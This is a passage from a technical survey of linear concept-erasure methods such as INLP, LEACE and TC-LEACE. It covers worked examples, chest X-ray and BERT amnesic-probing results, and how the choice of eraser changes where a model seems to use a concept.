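In all these samples the mean difference is a + βb. Here a is the difference between men and women in the same profession, b is the difference between professors and nurses of the same gender, and β is the proportion of men who are professors minus the proportion of women who are. Taking equal numbers of men and women doesn't remove the βb term, because β depends only on the proportion of professors within each gender.

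*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a version that doesn't assume that the effects of gender and profession simply add up. It splits the covariance between the representation and the concept into three terms:

Σ_XZ = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The subscript is 1 for professors and 0 for nurses, and q is the proportion of professors. Within each profession, c is the covariance between the representation and gender, ρ is the proportion of men, and m is the mean representation. In the original sample, the first two terms add up to (0.32, 0) and the last is (0.18, 0.3). All three add up to (0.5, 0.3), which points in the same direction as (2, 1.2). The last term is zero only if both professions have the same proportion of men or the same mean representation.

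### Why a probe uses the task feature

One might expect a good probe to ignore profession if gender's own coordinate is enough to classify everyone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may not. They consider a network trained on some main task, such as recognising professions, and a concept whose label is correlated with that task. They define the concept's own features as the entries of the representation that change when someone changes the concept in the input. Their assumptions mostly favour the probe:

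- The concept and the main task have separate entries in the representation.
- The concept's entries alone are enough for a linear classifier to separate the concept classes without error.
- The representation is fixed and centred on zero, and the probe is the linear classifier with the widest margin, as in an SVM.
- For the best probe that uses only the concept's entries, the task's entries also separate the concept classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

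Under these assumptions, the widest-margin probe always gives some weight to the task's entries. If a probe uses only the concept's entries, turning it towards the task's entries by a small angle θ reduces the nearest examples' distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to θ² but increases it by an amount proportional to θ. A small enough turn therefore moves all of them further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough turn still leaves them outside the wider margin.

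For example, suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is profession, with male professors at (1, 1), male nurses at (3, −1), female nurses at (−1, −1) and female professors at (−3, 1). The gender coordinate alone classifies everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of 1. The widest margin is √2, which an SVM achieves with the direction (1, 1), giving profession as much weight as gender. This happens even if the four groups are equally large, in which case the difference between the male and female means lies exactly on the gender axis.

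If INLP removes this probe's direction, it mixes the two features. Suppose a fixed profession classifier uses only the second coordinate, which is 1 for every professor. After the projection, that coordinate is 0 for male professors and 2 for female ones, so the classifier's output now depends on gender when it didn't before. Kumar and colleagues point out that later projections can't reverse the mixing, because a projection has no inverse.

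Their theorem also covers a more extreme case, in which the probe gives the concept's features no weight. INLP's first projection then damages the task features, or deletes the task feature completely if there is only one, and leaves the concept untouched. They call this case very unlikely, but their assumptions rule it out for a widest-margin probe. The concept's features separate the classes perfectly, so a probe that used only the task features could widen its margin by giving the concept's features a small weight.

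But INLP can come close to the extreme case. Suppose the sample contains only male professors at (1, 10) and female nurses at (−1, −10). The probe direction is (1, 10), and removing it leaves about a tenth of any difference in profession and almost all of any difference in gender. Mean projection would remove the same line, because gender and profession are perfectly correlated in this sample.

### Testing INLP on classifiers that ignore the concept

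To test INLP on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that didn't use the concept, by training each one on examples that all had the same concept label. Removing the concept should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. They then ran INLP on each classifier's representations without retraining the classifier, and varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data given to INLP, where agreement half the time means no correlation.

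| Data | Main task | Concept to remove | Classifier's accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance at every level of correlation |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words, such as "never" | Chance at every level except no correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% if the labels were correlated |
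| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from dialect and location | Below 60% if the labels were correlated |

Stopping at the first drop in accuracy didn't solve the problem. The experimenters could change the length of the artificial sentences directly, so they measured how much this changed the classifier's predictions. With labels that agreed 80 per cent of the time, accuracy began to fall after about seven projections. By then, the classifier relied on length more than it had before INLP, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

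An experimenter using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from these drops in accuracy that the classifiers had used the concept.

Correlation causes only part of the damage. On the artificial sentences, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation, presumably because INLP removed so many directions. Stronger correlation only made it fall sooner. But on MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance only when the labels were correlated, which is hard to explain by the number of projections alone.

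Kumar and colleagues found a related problem with adversarial training, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a second classifier from predicting the concept. On MultiNLI, the second classifier's accuracy fell only to the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. It would fall no further even if training had removed all the concept's own features, because the task features would still predict the concept that often. We therefore can't tell from this accuracy whether the removal succeeded.

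Ravfogel has replied that constructions in which INLP finds the wrong subspace certainly exist, but that the methods are effective in practice. He added that experimenters can try to measure how robust the subspace is, as he and his co-authors did in *Amnesic Probing*. The R-LACE results on biographies give him some support, since removing one direction hid gender and barely lowered profession accuracy.

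That is good evidence that an eraser can hide a concept without ruining a task. It is weaker evidence about where the concept is, since a direction that mixes gender with a little of profession could give the same result. The failures that Kumar and colleagues found also occurred outside constructed examples, since three of their four datasets were real text represented by a trained language model. But they set the strength of the correlation themselves, so their results don't show how often such strong correlations occur in practice.

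### Erasure overall and erasure within each class

Suppose an experimenter exactly erases gender from the original sample of biographies. Every rank-one eraser removes the line through (2, 1.2), and only one number per person remains. Up to scale, it is five times the profession coordinate minus three times the gender coordinate:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 2 | 8 |
| Nurses | −8 | −2 |

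The average is zero for men, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, and it is also zero for women, so the edited representation linearly guards gender over the whole sample. But within each profession, women score 6 points more than men, so anyone who knows a person's profession can read their gender from the score. The edit also made the two most common groups, male professors and female nurses, harder to tell apart.

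*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that no eraser can avoid this trade-off. Suppose β is not zero and the edited representation linearly guards gender overall. Then no linear score can have different averages for the two professions and also have equal averages for men and women within each profession. If a score averaged g₁ for professors and g₀ for nurses, whatever their gender, its averages for men and women would differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ = g₀, so the score has the same average for both professions.

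The theorem applies to every method that achieves guardedness overall, including SPLINCE. A similar result holds for the stronger goal of making the representation independent of the concept. If the task and concept labels are correlated, any such representation that still contains information about the task must also contain information about the concept once the task label is known.

The paper proposes erasing the concept within each task class instead. Its method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), finds the mean difference between the concept groups in each class and removes the subspace that these differences span, which has at most two dimensions when there are two classes. In the example, it removes the gender axis and keeps profession. Gender then has no linear signal within either profession, but it remains predictable overall because profession predicts it.

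The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign that the patient had been treated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, so β was 0.77. The experimenters fitted the erasers on one group of patients, then used other patients to train attackers, which are classifiers that try to recover the concept. They measured all results by AUROC on a further group.

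| What the classifier predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the mathematics guarantees, and the attacker's score of 0.804 was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker given the diagnosis could still distinguish those that showed a tube from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.771.

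The theorem accounts for only a small part of that figure. Most of it comes from nonlinear information, which neither eraser is designed to remove. Some of the linear attacker's 0.606 comes from sampling error, because the eraser was fitted to a limited sample of other patients. In a later exploratory analysis, the experimenters eliminated this error by fitting LEACE to the released images themselves. The linear attacker still reached 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE reduced these figures to 0.502 and 0.483, roughly chance.

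The effect on the task was larger and matched the example. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs from images with neither feature with an AUROC of 0.949 when a tube was present and 0.886 when it was not. After LEACE, the AUROCs fell to 0.614 with a tube and 0.808 without, so the cases that followed the correlation became harder to detect than those that did not.

Subtracting each group's own mean, as Oracle LEACE does, can add information about the concept. In the biography example, male and female professors both start at 1 on the profession coordinate, and the subtraction moves the men to 0.4 and the women to 1.6. On the X-rays, a method of this kind raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within each diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

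The study also covered 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs represented by four networks. After LEACE, the attackers kept between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of their advantage over chance within each task class, again mostly by using nonlinear information. TC-LEACE preserved task performance better than LEACE when the two attributes were strongly associated, but slightly worse when they were weakly associated, probably because it removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one. Its average benefit to task performance across all pairs didn't pass the planned statistical test.

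### Estimating both subspaces together

TC-LEACE separates a concept from a task by comparing examples that have the same task label. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, use geometry instead. They assume that the concept and the task each have a linear subspace and that the two subspaces are perpendicular. The method works as follows:

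1. Train one logistic probe for the concept and another for the task at the same time, requiring their directions to be perpendicular.
2. Project out the task direction and train both probes again. Repeat until a statistical test finds no further task direction.
3. Keep the concept direction found at that point, project it out of the original vectors, and return to the first step.
4. When a test finds no further concept direction, remove all the concept directions found so far.

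In the biography example, a gender probe trained separately would tilt towards the profession axis, and a profession probe would tilt towards the gender axis. If the probes must stay perpendicular, rotating the gender probe towards the profession axis rotates the profession probe away from the gender axis, and vice versa. When both coordinates are equally noisy, the two tendencies to tilt cancel, so the probes lie along the gender and profession axes. Holstege and colleagues report that joint estimation was better than earlier methods at removing a concept without also removing task information on two image datasets and on MultiNLI.

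The result depends on the assumption that the two subspaces are perpendicular. Suppose the network also places men further along the profession coordinate, so that men and women in the same profession differ by (2, 1). That line is 63 degrees from the profession axis. Joint estimation returns perpendicular lines, so it must get at least one of the two wrong. A change of coordinates can produce this situation without losing any information. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may have mixed the features, and suggest a weaker interpretation in which the method looks for perpendicular parts of the two subspaces that still predict the labels well.

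TC-LEACE would find the line through (2, 1) without assuming anything about angles, but it needs examples of every combination of labels. If all the men in a sample are professors and all the women are nurses, men and women can't be compared within a profession. Even in the X-ray dataset, only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Comparing people within a profession also removes only the correlation between gender and the profession label. If most male professors in the sample teach engineering and most female professors teach literature, the gender difference among professors will include a difference in subject.

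### How far the subspace moves

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor *Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how far a new sample turns the removed subspace. We can estimate the angle from the reported values of β with the formula a + βb, if we assume the concept and task differences are perpendicular. The table gives the angle between the overall mean difference and the difference within each class. It ignores the sign of β and uses the average for each third of the facial attribute pairs.

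| Data | β | Angle if the two differences are equally large | Angle if the task difference is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.77 | 38° | 67° |
| Facial attributes, strongest associations | 0.226 | 13° | 34° |
| Facial attributes, middle third | 0.063 | 4° | 11° |
| Facial attributes, weakest associations | 0.013 | 1° | 2° |

Balancing the sample would therefore turn the line only slightly for most of the facial attribute pairs, but for the X-rays it could turn the line so far that the original line would be a poor guide to where the network represents a chest tube.

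Some labelling errors also turn the line. If annotators mislabel people's gender at random, the class means move closer together, but the line between them keeps its direction. If they mistake half of the female professors in the original biography sample for men, the angle between the line and the gender axis increases from 31 to 38 degrees. A larger sample labelled in the same way would have the same error.

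An eraser can also fail when the population changes, even if the network and the meaning of the label stay the same. Mean projection fitted to the original biographies makes the averages for men and women identical in that sample. On the balanced sample, the same projection leaves the averages 1.03 apart, about half the original distance of 2. A projection fitted to the balanced sample and applied to the original one also leaves about half the distance.

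## How the choice of eraser changes where a model seems to use a concept

Researchers who study the same network with the same data and labels can disagree about where it uses a concept if they choose different erasers. This is easiest to see in amnesic probing, which erases a concept partway through a network and measures how much worse the network then performs.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

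Elazar and colleagues introduced the method with experiments on BERT, which predicts words from the surrounding text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Check that a linear probe can predict the property from the representations at some layer.
2. Fit an eraser to those representations. Elazar and colleagues used INLP and stopped when the latest probe was no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
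3. Run the rest of the network on the edited representations without retraining it, and record how often it predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions. Only a larger drop than this counts as evidence that the network uses the property.
5. Attach the correct label to each edited representation, as a list of 32 learned numbers, and retrain the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

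The main experiment edited the output of BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so the unedited model was right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after INLP, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (the word's grammatical role) | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
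| Fine part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words but doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, even though a linear probe could detect them with about 84 per cent accuracy. Across the six properties, how well a probe could detect a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property hurt word prediction.

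The damage is much more closely correlated with the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues note that they didn't control for this number across properties, and they decline to rank the properties by importance.

The last column also needs a different baseline, because adding the labels without erasing anything raised accuracy by three to four points. Full recovery therefore means about 97 or 98 per cent. Accuracy recovers almost completely for coarse part of speech but falls more than 20 points short for dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues infer that INLP removed unrelated features along with the dependency labels.

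### Part of speech at layer 6 or layer 11

*LEACE* repeated the test for part of speech on the same version of BERT, editing one layer at a time. In this comparison, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. After INLP's twenty rounds, a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

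With the results from the original study, the same question now has several answers:

| Test on BERT | Where part of speech seems to matter most |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probes | Earlier layers |
| INLP in *LEACE* | Layer 6 |
| LEACE | Layer 11 |
| INLP in the original study, word visible | Layer 11 |
| INLP in the original study, word hidden | Around layer 3, and layer 12 |

In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, INLP's effect also peaked at layer 11 when the word was visible, which complicates the contrast between erasers. They measured how much further accuracy fell after INLP than after removing the same number of random directions at the same layer. The random control in *LEACE* removed only 18 directions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 360. If BERT's middle layers are especially sensitive to losing hundreds of dimensions, whichever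 they are, INLP's effect could peak at layer 6 whatever concept it was erasing. Removing 360 random directions at each layer would test this. The two studies also used different sets of tags and different numbers of rounds, so the control may not explain the whole difference.

A late peak may not mean that the network uses the concept late, because later layers can recover a concept after an erasure. A word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so nonlinear layers can work it out again. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure in the upper half of the network, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so an erasure at layer 11 leaves only one layer to recover the concept. An early erasure might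 do little harm even if a layer soon afterwards uses the concept.

Another difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, is that the apparent location can change even when the eraser and the network stay the same. BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden words, and hiding the word moves the apparent location from layer 11 to layers 3 and 12. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the effects in the two settings, because INLP removed a different number of dimensions in each.

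### Three erasers with the same controls

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the whole procedure with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They tested three of the original six properties because data for the other three weren't available. The table gives their results for the last layer with the word visible. Accuracy before any edit was 94.12 per cent.

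| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after erasure, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 87.06% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% | 96.75% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% | 96.58% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% | 92.23% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% | 96.81% |
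| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 96.56% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 96.80% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 96.79% |

All three erasers hid dependency labels fairly well. A new probe was right 9.7 per cent of the time after INLP and 14.3 per cent after each of the others, compared with 11.4 per cent for always guessing the most common label. But the labels' apparent importance to BERT ranged from 7 percentage points with LEACE to 85 with INLP.

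The eraser also affects which property seems most important. INLP does the most damage when it erases dependency labels, while mean projection and LEACE do the most damage when they erase fine part of speech. With mean projection, for example, erasing fine part of speech lowers the score by 29 points, and erasing dependency labels lowers it by 15.

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link between these properties and BERT's predictions. However, the random control was much harsher than it appears, because its 779 directions span all 768 of BERT's dimensions, and removing them leaves no information about the input. The resulting accuracy of 4.67 per cent is what the word-prediction step achieves without that information. The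 same figure appears in both studies whenever the random directions outnumber the dimensions.

INLP's 779 directions overlapped. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP lowered the rank of the test vectors (the number of independent directions they span) by 629, from 739 to 110. A fair control would therefore remove about 629 random directions. In the original study, removing 738 random directions left 30 dimensions and an accuracy of 12.31 per cent, higher than INLP's 8.74 per cent with 110 dimensions left. So INLP probably does more damage to BERT than an equally large random removal, although this still wouldn't show that the loss of dependency labels caused the damage.

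The number of directions removed also explains the largest difference between the reproduction and the original. For fine part of speech, INLP ran for 17 rounds in the reproduction and 13 in the original, so it removed 765 directions instead of 585. The random control therefore left 3 dimensions instead of 183, and its accuracy fell from 56.47 to 4.86 per cent. As a result, fine part of speech passed the control in the original but failed it in the reproduction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to random factors in training the probes. For coarse part of speech, the conclusion was the same in both studies, although accuracy after INLP was 72.95 per cent in the reproduction and 61.92 per cent in the original.

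Mean projection and LEACE also lowered accuracy much less than INLP when the word was hidden. Erasing dependency labels reduced accuracy from 56.98 per cent to 16.96 per cent with INLP, 44.61 per cent with mean projection and 48.20 per cent with LEACE. The published figures come from single runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of eraser also affects which words seem to depend on part of speech. INLP reduced accuracy on particles by 44 points and on adpositions, such as "in" and "of", by 22, while mean projection and LEACE reduced neither. All three reduced accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", by more than 67 points. These per-category figures appear to rest on few examples, but Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. After they erased part of speech with INLP, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and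 "a" with "final" in another.

Elazar and colleagues infer that part of speech matters more for classes with few members. Another possible explanation is that erasing such a class removes the identity of its words. Since "the" and "a" make up a large share of determiners, the average determiner vector is close to their vectors. Removing the direction towards that average removes much of what distinguishes these two words from other words, whether or not BERT uses the category "determiner".

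### Erasure at every layer

*LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer so that later layers can't restore it in linear form. The method fits an eraser to the first layer's input and applies it. It then runs that layer on the edited vectors, fits and applies a new eraser to the output, and repeats this through the rest of the network. Fitting every eraser to the unedited network might not work, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

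The experiment used two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, with part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. It measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions, so lower is better. The random control removed as many directions as the rank of the cross-covariance matrix at every layer. The last column gives the result of predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

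| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

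In LLaMA 7B, SAL increased the number of bits by 2.55 and LEACE by 1.04. *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech and that an experimenter who had only SAL would have overestimated how much. The choice of eraser also affects comparisons between models. The damage from LEACE grows steadily with the size of the LLaMA model, which might suggest that larger models depend more on part of speech, but the damage from SAL is about the same for all three models.

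Some of these losses are too large for missing information alone to explain. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequencies would do better than all seven models after SAL and three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. The edited vectors must therefore also be causing errors in the later layers, which have never received inputs like them. This damage adds to the apparent importance of part of speech, even with LEACE, which changes the vectors least.

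### Why erasers that remove the same subspace disagree

INLP does more damage than the other methods partly because it removes many more directions. The number of directions can't explain why mean projection and LEACE disagree, because both remove the mean-difference subspace when fitted to the same vectors and labels. SAL also removes this subspace when it uses enough directions. (The 41, 45 and 12 directions in the comparison on BERT equal the number of classes, so each count includes at least one redundant direction.) Much of the disagreement must therefore come from what the methods retain.

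The control with labels supports this explanation. Projections with the same nullspace are equivalent for a retrained linear reader, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues retrained a linear word-prediction step for this control. Before retraining, accuracy for dependency labels was 79.49 per cent with mean projection and 86.82 per cent with LEACE. After retraining, the accuracies were almost identical, at 96.75 and 96.58 per cent. Because retraining eliminates the difference, the control doesn't show which method disturbed the original network less.

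The methods also differ in that LEACE adds a constant to preserve the mean of the vectors, while SAL as *LEACE* implemented it does not. Suppose the mean is (5, 0) and both classes differ from it only along the horizontal axis. An orthogonal projection without a constant moves the mean to (0, 0), and one with the right constant leaves it at (5, 0). Both erase the concept equally well, but a fixed network might respond very differently to the two. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues don't mention a constant in their description of mean projection. Giving every method the same constant would show how much of the disagreement comes from the retained subspace.

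Concept scrubbing introduces two more differences. First, the experimenters sometimes mixed LEACE with SAL to stop the vectors from growing, so some of the LEACE results may partly reflect SAL. Second, the methods are sure to remove the same subspace only at the first layer. At later layers, each method is fitted to vectors that its own earlier edits have changed, so the class means can differ too.

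A smaller drop in performance is not necessarily a better estimate of how much the network uses the concept. LEACE replaces what it removes with the best linear estimate from the remaining information. If the network relies on a feature that this estimate partly reconstructs, performance will fall less than if the feature had disappeared. Whether that is the right comparison depends on what the experimenter means by a network without the concept, and changing the representation as little as possible is only one way to define it.

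### When erasure changes nothing

Removing fewer dimensions makes general damage easier to rule out but a lack of effect harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where it was known which properties should matter. The models had to decide whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun replaced. "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but "I don't own a dog" doesn't imply "I don't own an animal". The answer depends on how the nouns are related and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

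They used INLP to erase these properties from the vector that five BERT and RoBERTa models pass to their final classifier. (RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic design as BERT.) The model with the clearest representations of both properties had an accuracy of 79.8 per cent before the edit. Erasing either property changed this by at most 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3 points. By the usual reasoning, the model uses neither property, even though these properties determine the answer.

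They then erased the answer itself. A probe's accuracy at predicting the answer from that model's vectors fell from 78 to 41 per cent, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Model accuracy fell by 16.5 points in another RoBERTa model and rose by 0.1 points in a third. The two BERT models provide little evidence here, because probes could barely predict the answer from their vectors even before the edit.

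Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions, or that the vectors contained redundant copies of the information. But a linear probe should also be able to use any copy that a linear classifier can, so a linear final classifier couldn't have stayed 78 per cent accurate on vectors from which no linear probe could predict the answer. The paper describes the model's last layer as linear, but the standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear step before that layer. The classifier may therefore have used nonlinear information, which INLP doesn't target, or the probes may have missed remaining linear information.

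When erasing a concept has no effect on accuracy, the random control can't show whether the concept matters, because removing a few random directions from such large vectors had no effect either. Elazar and colleagues had treated a similar result for phrase boundaries as evidence that BERT didn't use them.

A weak control can also make an effect look more specific than it is. Removing 41 random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes, on average, about 5 per cent of a vector's squared length. When mean projection was used to erase dependency labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.83 between the original and erased vectors, which implies that it removed roughly 30 per cent. The random control therefore removed the same number of directions but changed the vectors much less. A stricter control would favour random directions along which the vectors vary more,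 as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did with word vectors.

Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse test, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else. They added these directions back one round at a time and measured the model's accuracy after each. Accuracy rose sharply when they kept the directions for the answer or for both properties together, and almost as sharply for the relation between the nouns. For the type of context, accuracy didn't rise much faster than with random directions.

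INLP's directions work better for this test than for removal. In the earlier two-variable example, keeping only the probe direction preserves S exactly, but removing it leaves a mixture from which a new probe can still predict the concept. So a good result from keeping INLP's directions doesn't show that removing them would erase the concept.

In the reverse test, a single random control can also be badly misleading, because accuracy with as few as three random directions could match that of the full vectors or fall far below it. Accuracy tends to rise, too, as an experimenter restores more directions of any kind. Rozanova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with many random subspaces of the same size. They add that the kept directions may include features merely correlated with the concept.

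### Checks beyond BERT

Researchers can supplement random controls by testing a task that shouldn't need the concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing with LEACE to remove syntactic information from models trained on translation and on converting sentences into formal representations of their meaning. It also tested whether a linear classifier could still translate individual content words from English to Japanese, which doesn't require syntax. Accuracy fell only slightly, which is better evidence of selective erasure than a comparison with random directions.

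*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines two such checks into one score. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity measures how well it leaves other concepts alone. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores poorly because it isn't complete. Both checks are needed because, according to Barez and colleagues, leftover information and damage to other concepts each undermine causal conclusions from amnesic probing.

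No known 2026 study compares erasers by repeating amnesic probing on a current language model. The closest is *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used R-LACE and INLP to erase information about whether a model's answer was correct. In three models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, R-LACE reduced a probe's AUROC from above 0.9 to about 0.5, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.72 and 0.75. These figures measure how well a probe can detect correctness after erasure, not how the models' answers change. *LIBERTy* (2026) measures changes in predictions, including those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but it tests only one eraser, LEACE. The evidence that the choice of eraser changes where a model seems to use a concept therefore still comes mainly from BERT.

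## Whether the subspace a model uses can be singled out

A natural reply is that these disagreements come from the tools, not the network. A trained network's weights are fixed, so its later layers either use a given subspace or they don't. On this view, a concept's true location is the subspace the network uses, and a good enough experiment would find it.

The view works for the nouns in the plane, where we chose what the single reader uses. But a trained network has many readers in many layers. Experimenters mostly learn about them by changing part of a representation and checking whether the output changes as expected, but several subspaces can pass that test.

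### Chains and copies

Suppose an early layer computes a noun's gender, a middle layer passes it on, and a late layer uses it to choose an article. If each later layer gets gender only from the layer before, erasing it at any of the three stops the network from choosing the right article. Three experimenters could each erase gender at a different layer and correctly conclude that the network depends on gender there. Their findings would conflict only if one of them also claimed that the network depends on gender at no other layer.

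Copies behave differently. Let Z be 1 for a masculine noun and −1 for a feminine one, and let the representation have two coordinates,

x₁ = Z + n₁ and x₂ = Z + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Mean projection, LEACE and the first round of least-squares INLP all remove the same direction, (1, 1), with the same orthogonal projection. Afterwards the first coordinate is (n₁ − n₂)/2 and the second is its negative, so neither contains any trace of gender. Removing one direction has erased both copies. A guarding rank of one therefore doesn't mean that the network stores the concept in one place, even when every eraser agrees on the direction.

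The table gives the accuracy of four networks that use these coordinates in different ways, and of a new linear probe trained after each edit.

| What predicts gender | No edit | Remove (1, 1) | Set x₁ to zero | Set x₂ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reads x₁ | 84% | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| Network that reads x₂ | 84% | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| Network that reads x₁ + x₂ | 92% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
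| Network that reads x₁, or x₂ if x₁ is zero | 84% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| New linear probe | 92% | 50% | 84% | 84% |

Complete erasure has the same effect on all four networks, so it can't distinguish them. Setting x₁ to zero disables the network that reads x₁, although a probe can still read gender from x₂. The network with a backup still works when either coordinate alone is set to zero, so testing the coordinates one at a time might suggest that it uses neither.

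We can tell most of these networks apart by setting each coordinate to zero in turn, but only because we know where the copies are. In a trained network, the copies could lie along any two directions, and an eraser fitted to the labels would return only a mixture of them.

### Writing directions and reading directions

Even with one copy and one reader, "the direction the network uses" can mean two things. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. The first claim is that a network writes features linearly, so that a representation is a sum

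x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the value of a feature and aᵢ is the direction that writes it. The other is that a linear reader with weights bᵢ can recover zᵢ. For that to work, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1, and bᵢ · aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j. Neither condition requires aᵢ and bᵢ to point the same way.

Garg and colleagues prove that the angle between the directions used to read and write a feature can be almost 90 degrees, compared with the 45 degrees we saw earlier between a probe direction and the mean difference. They take nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one cᵢ for each feature plus a* and b*, and set aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*. The added terms barely change the dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ, which stays close to 1, but they lengthen both vectors, so the cosine between them falls to about 1/(1 + λ²).

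With two features, four dimensions and λ = 3, the construction is exact:

- a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0) write the features.
- b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3) read them.

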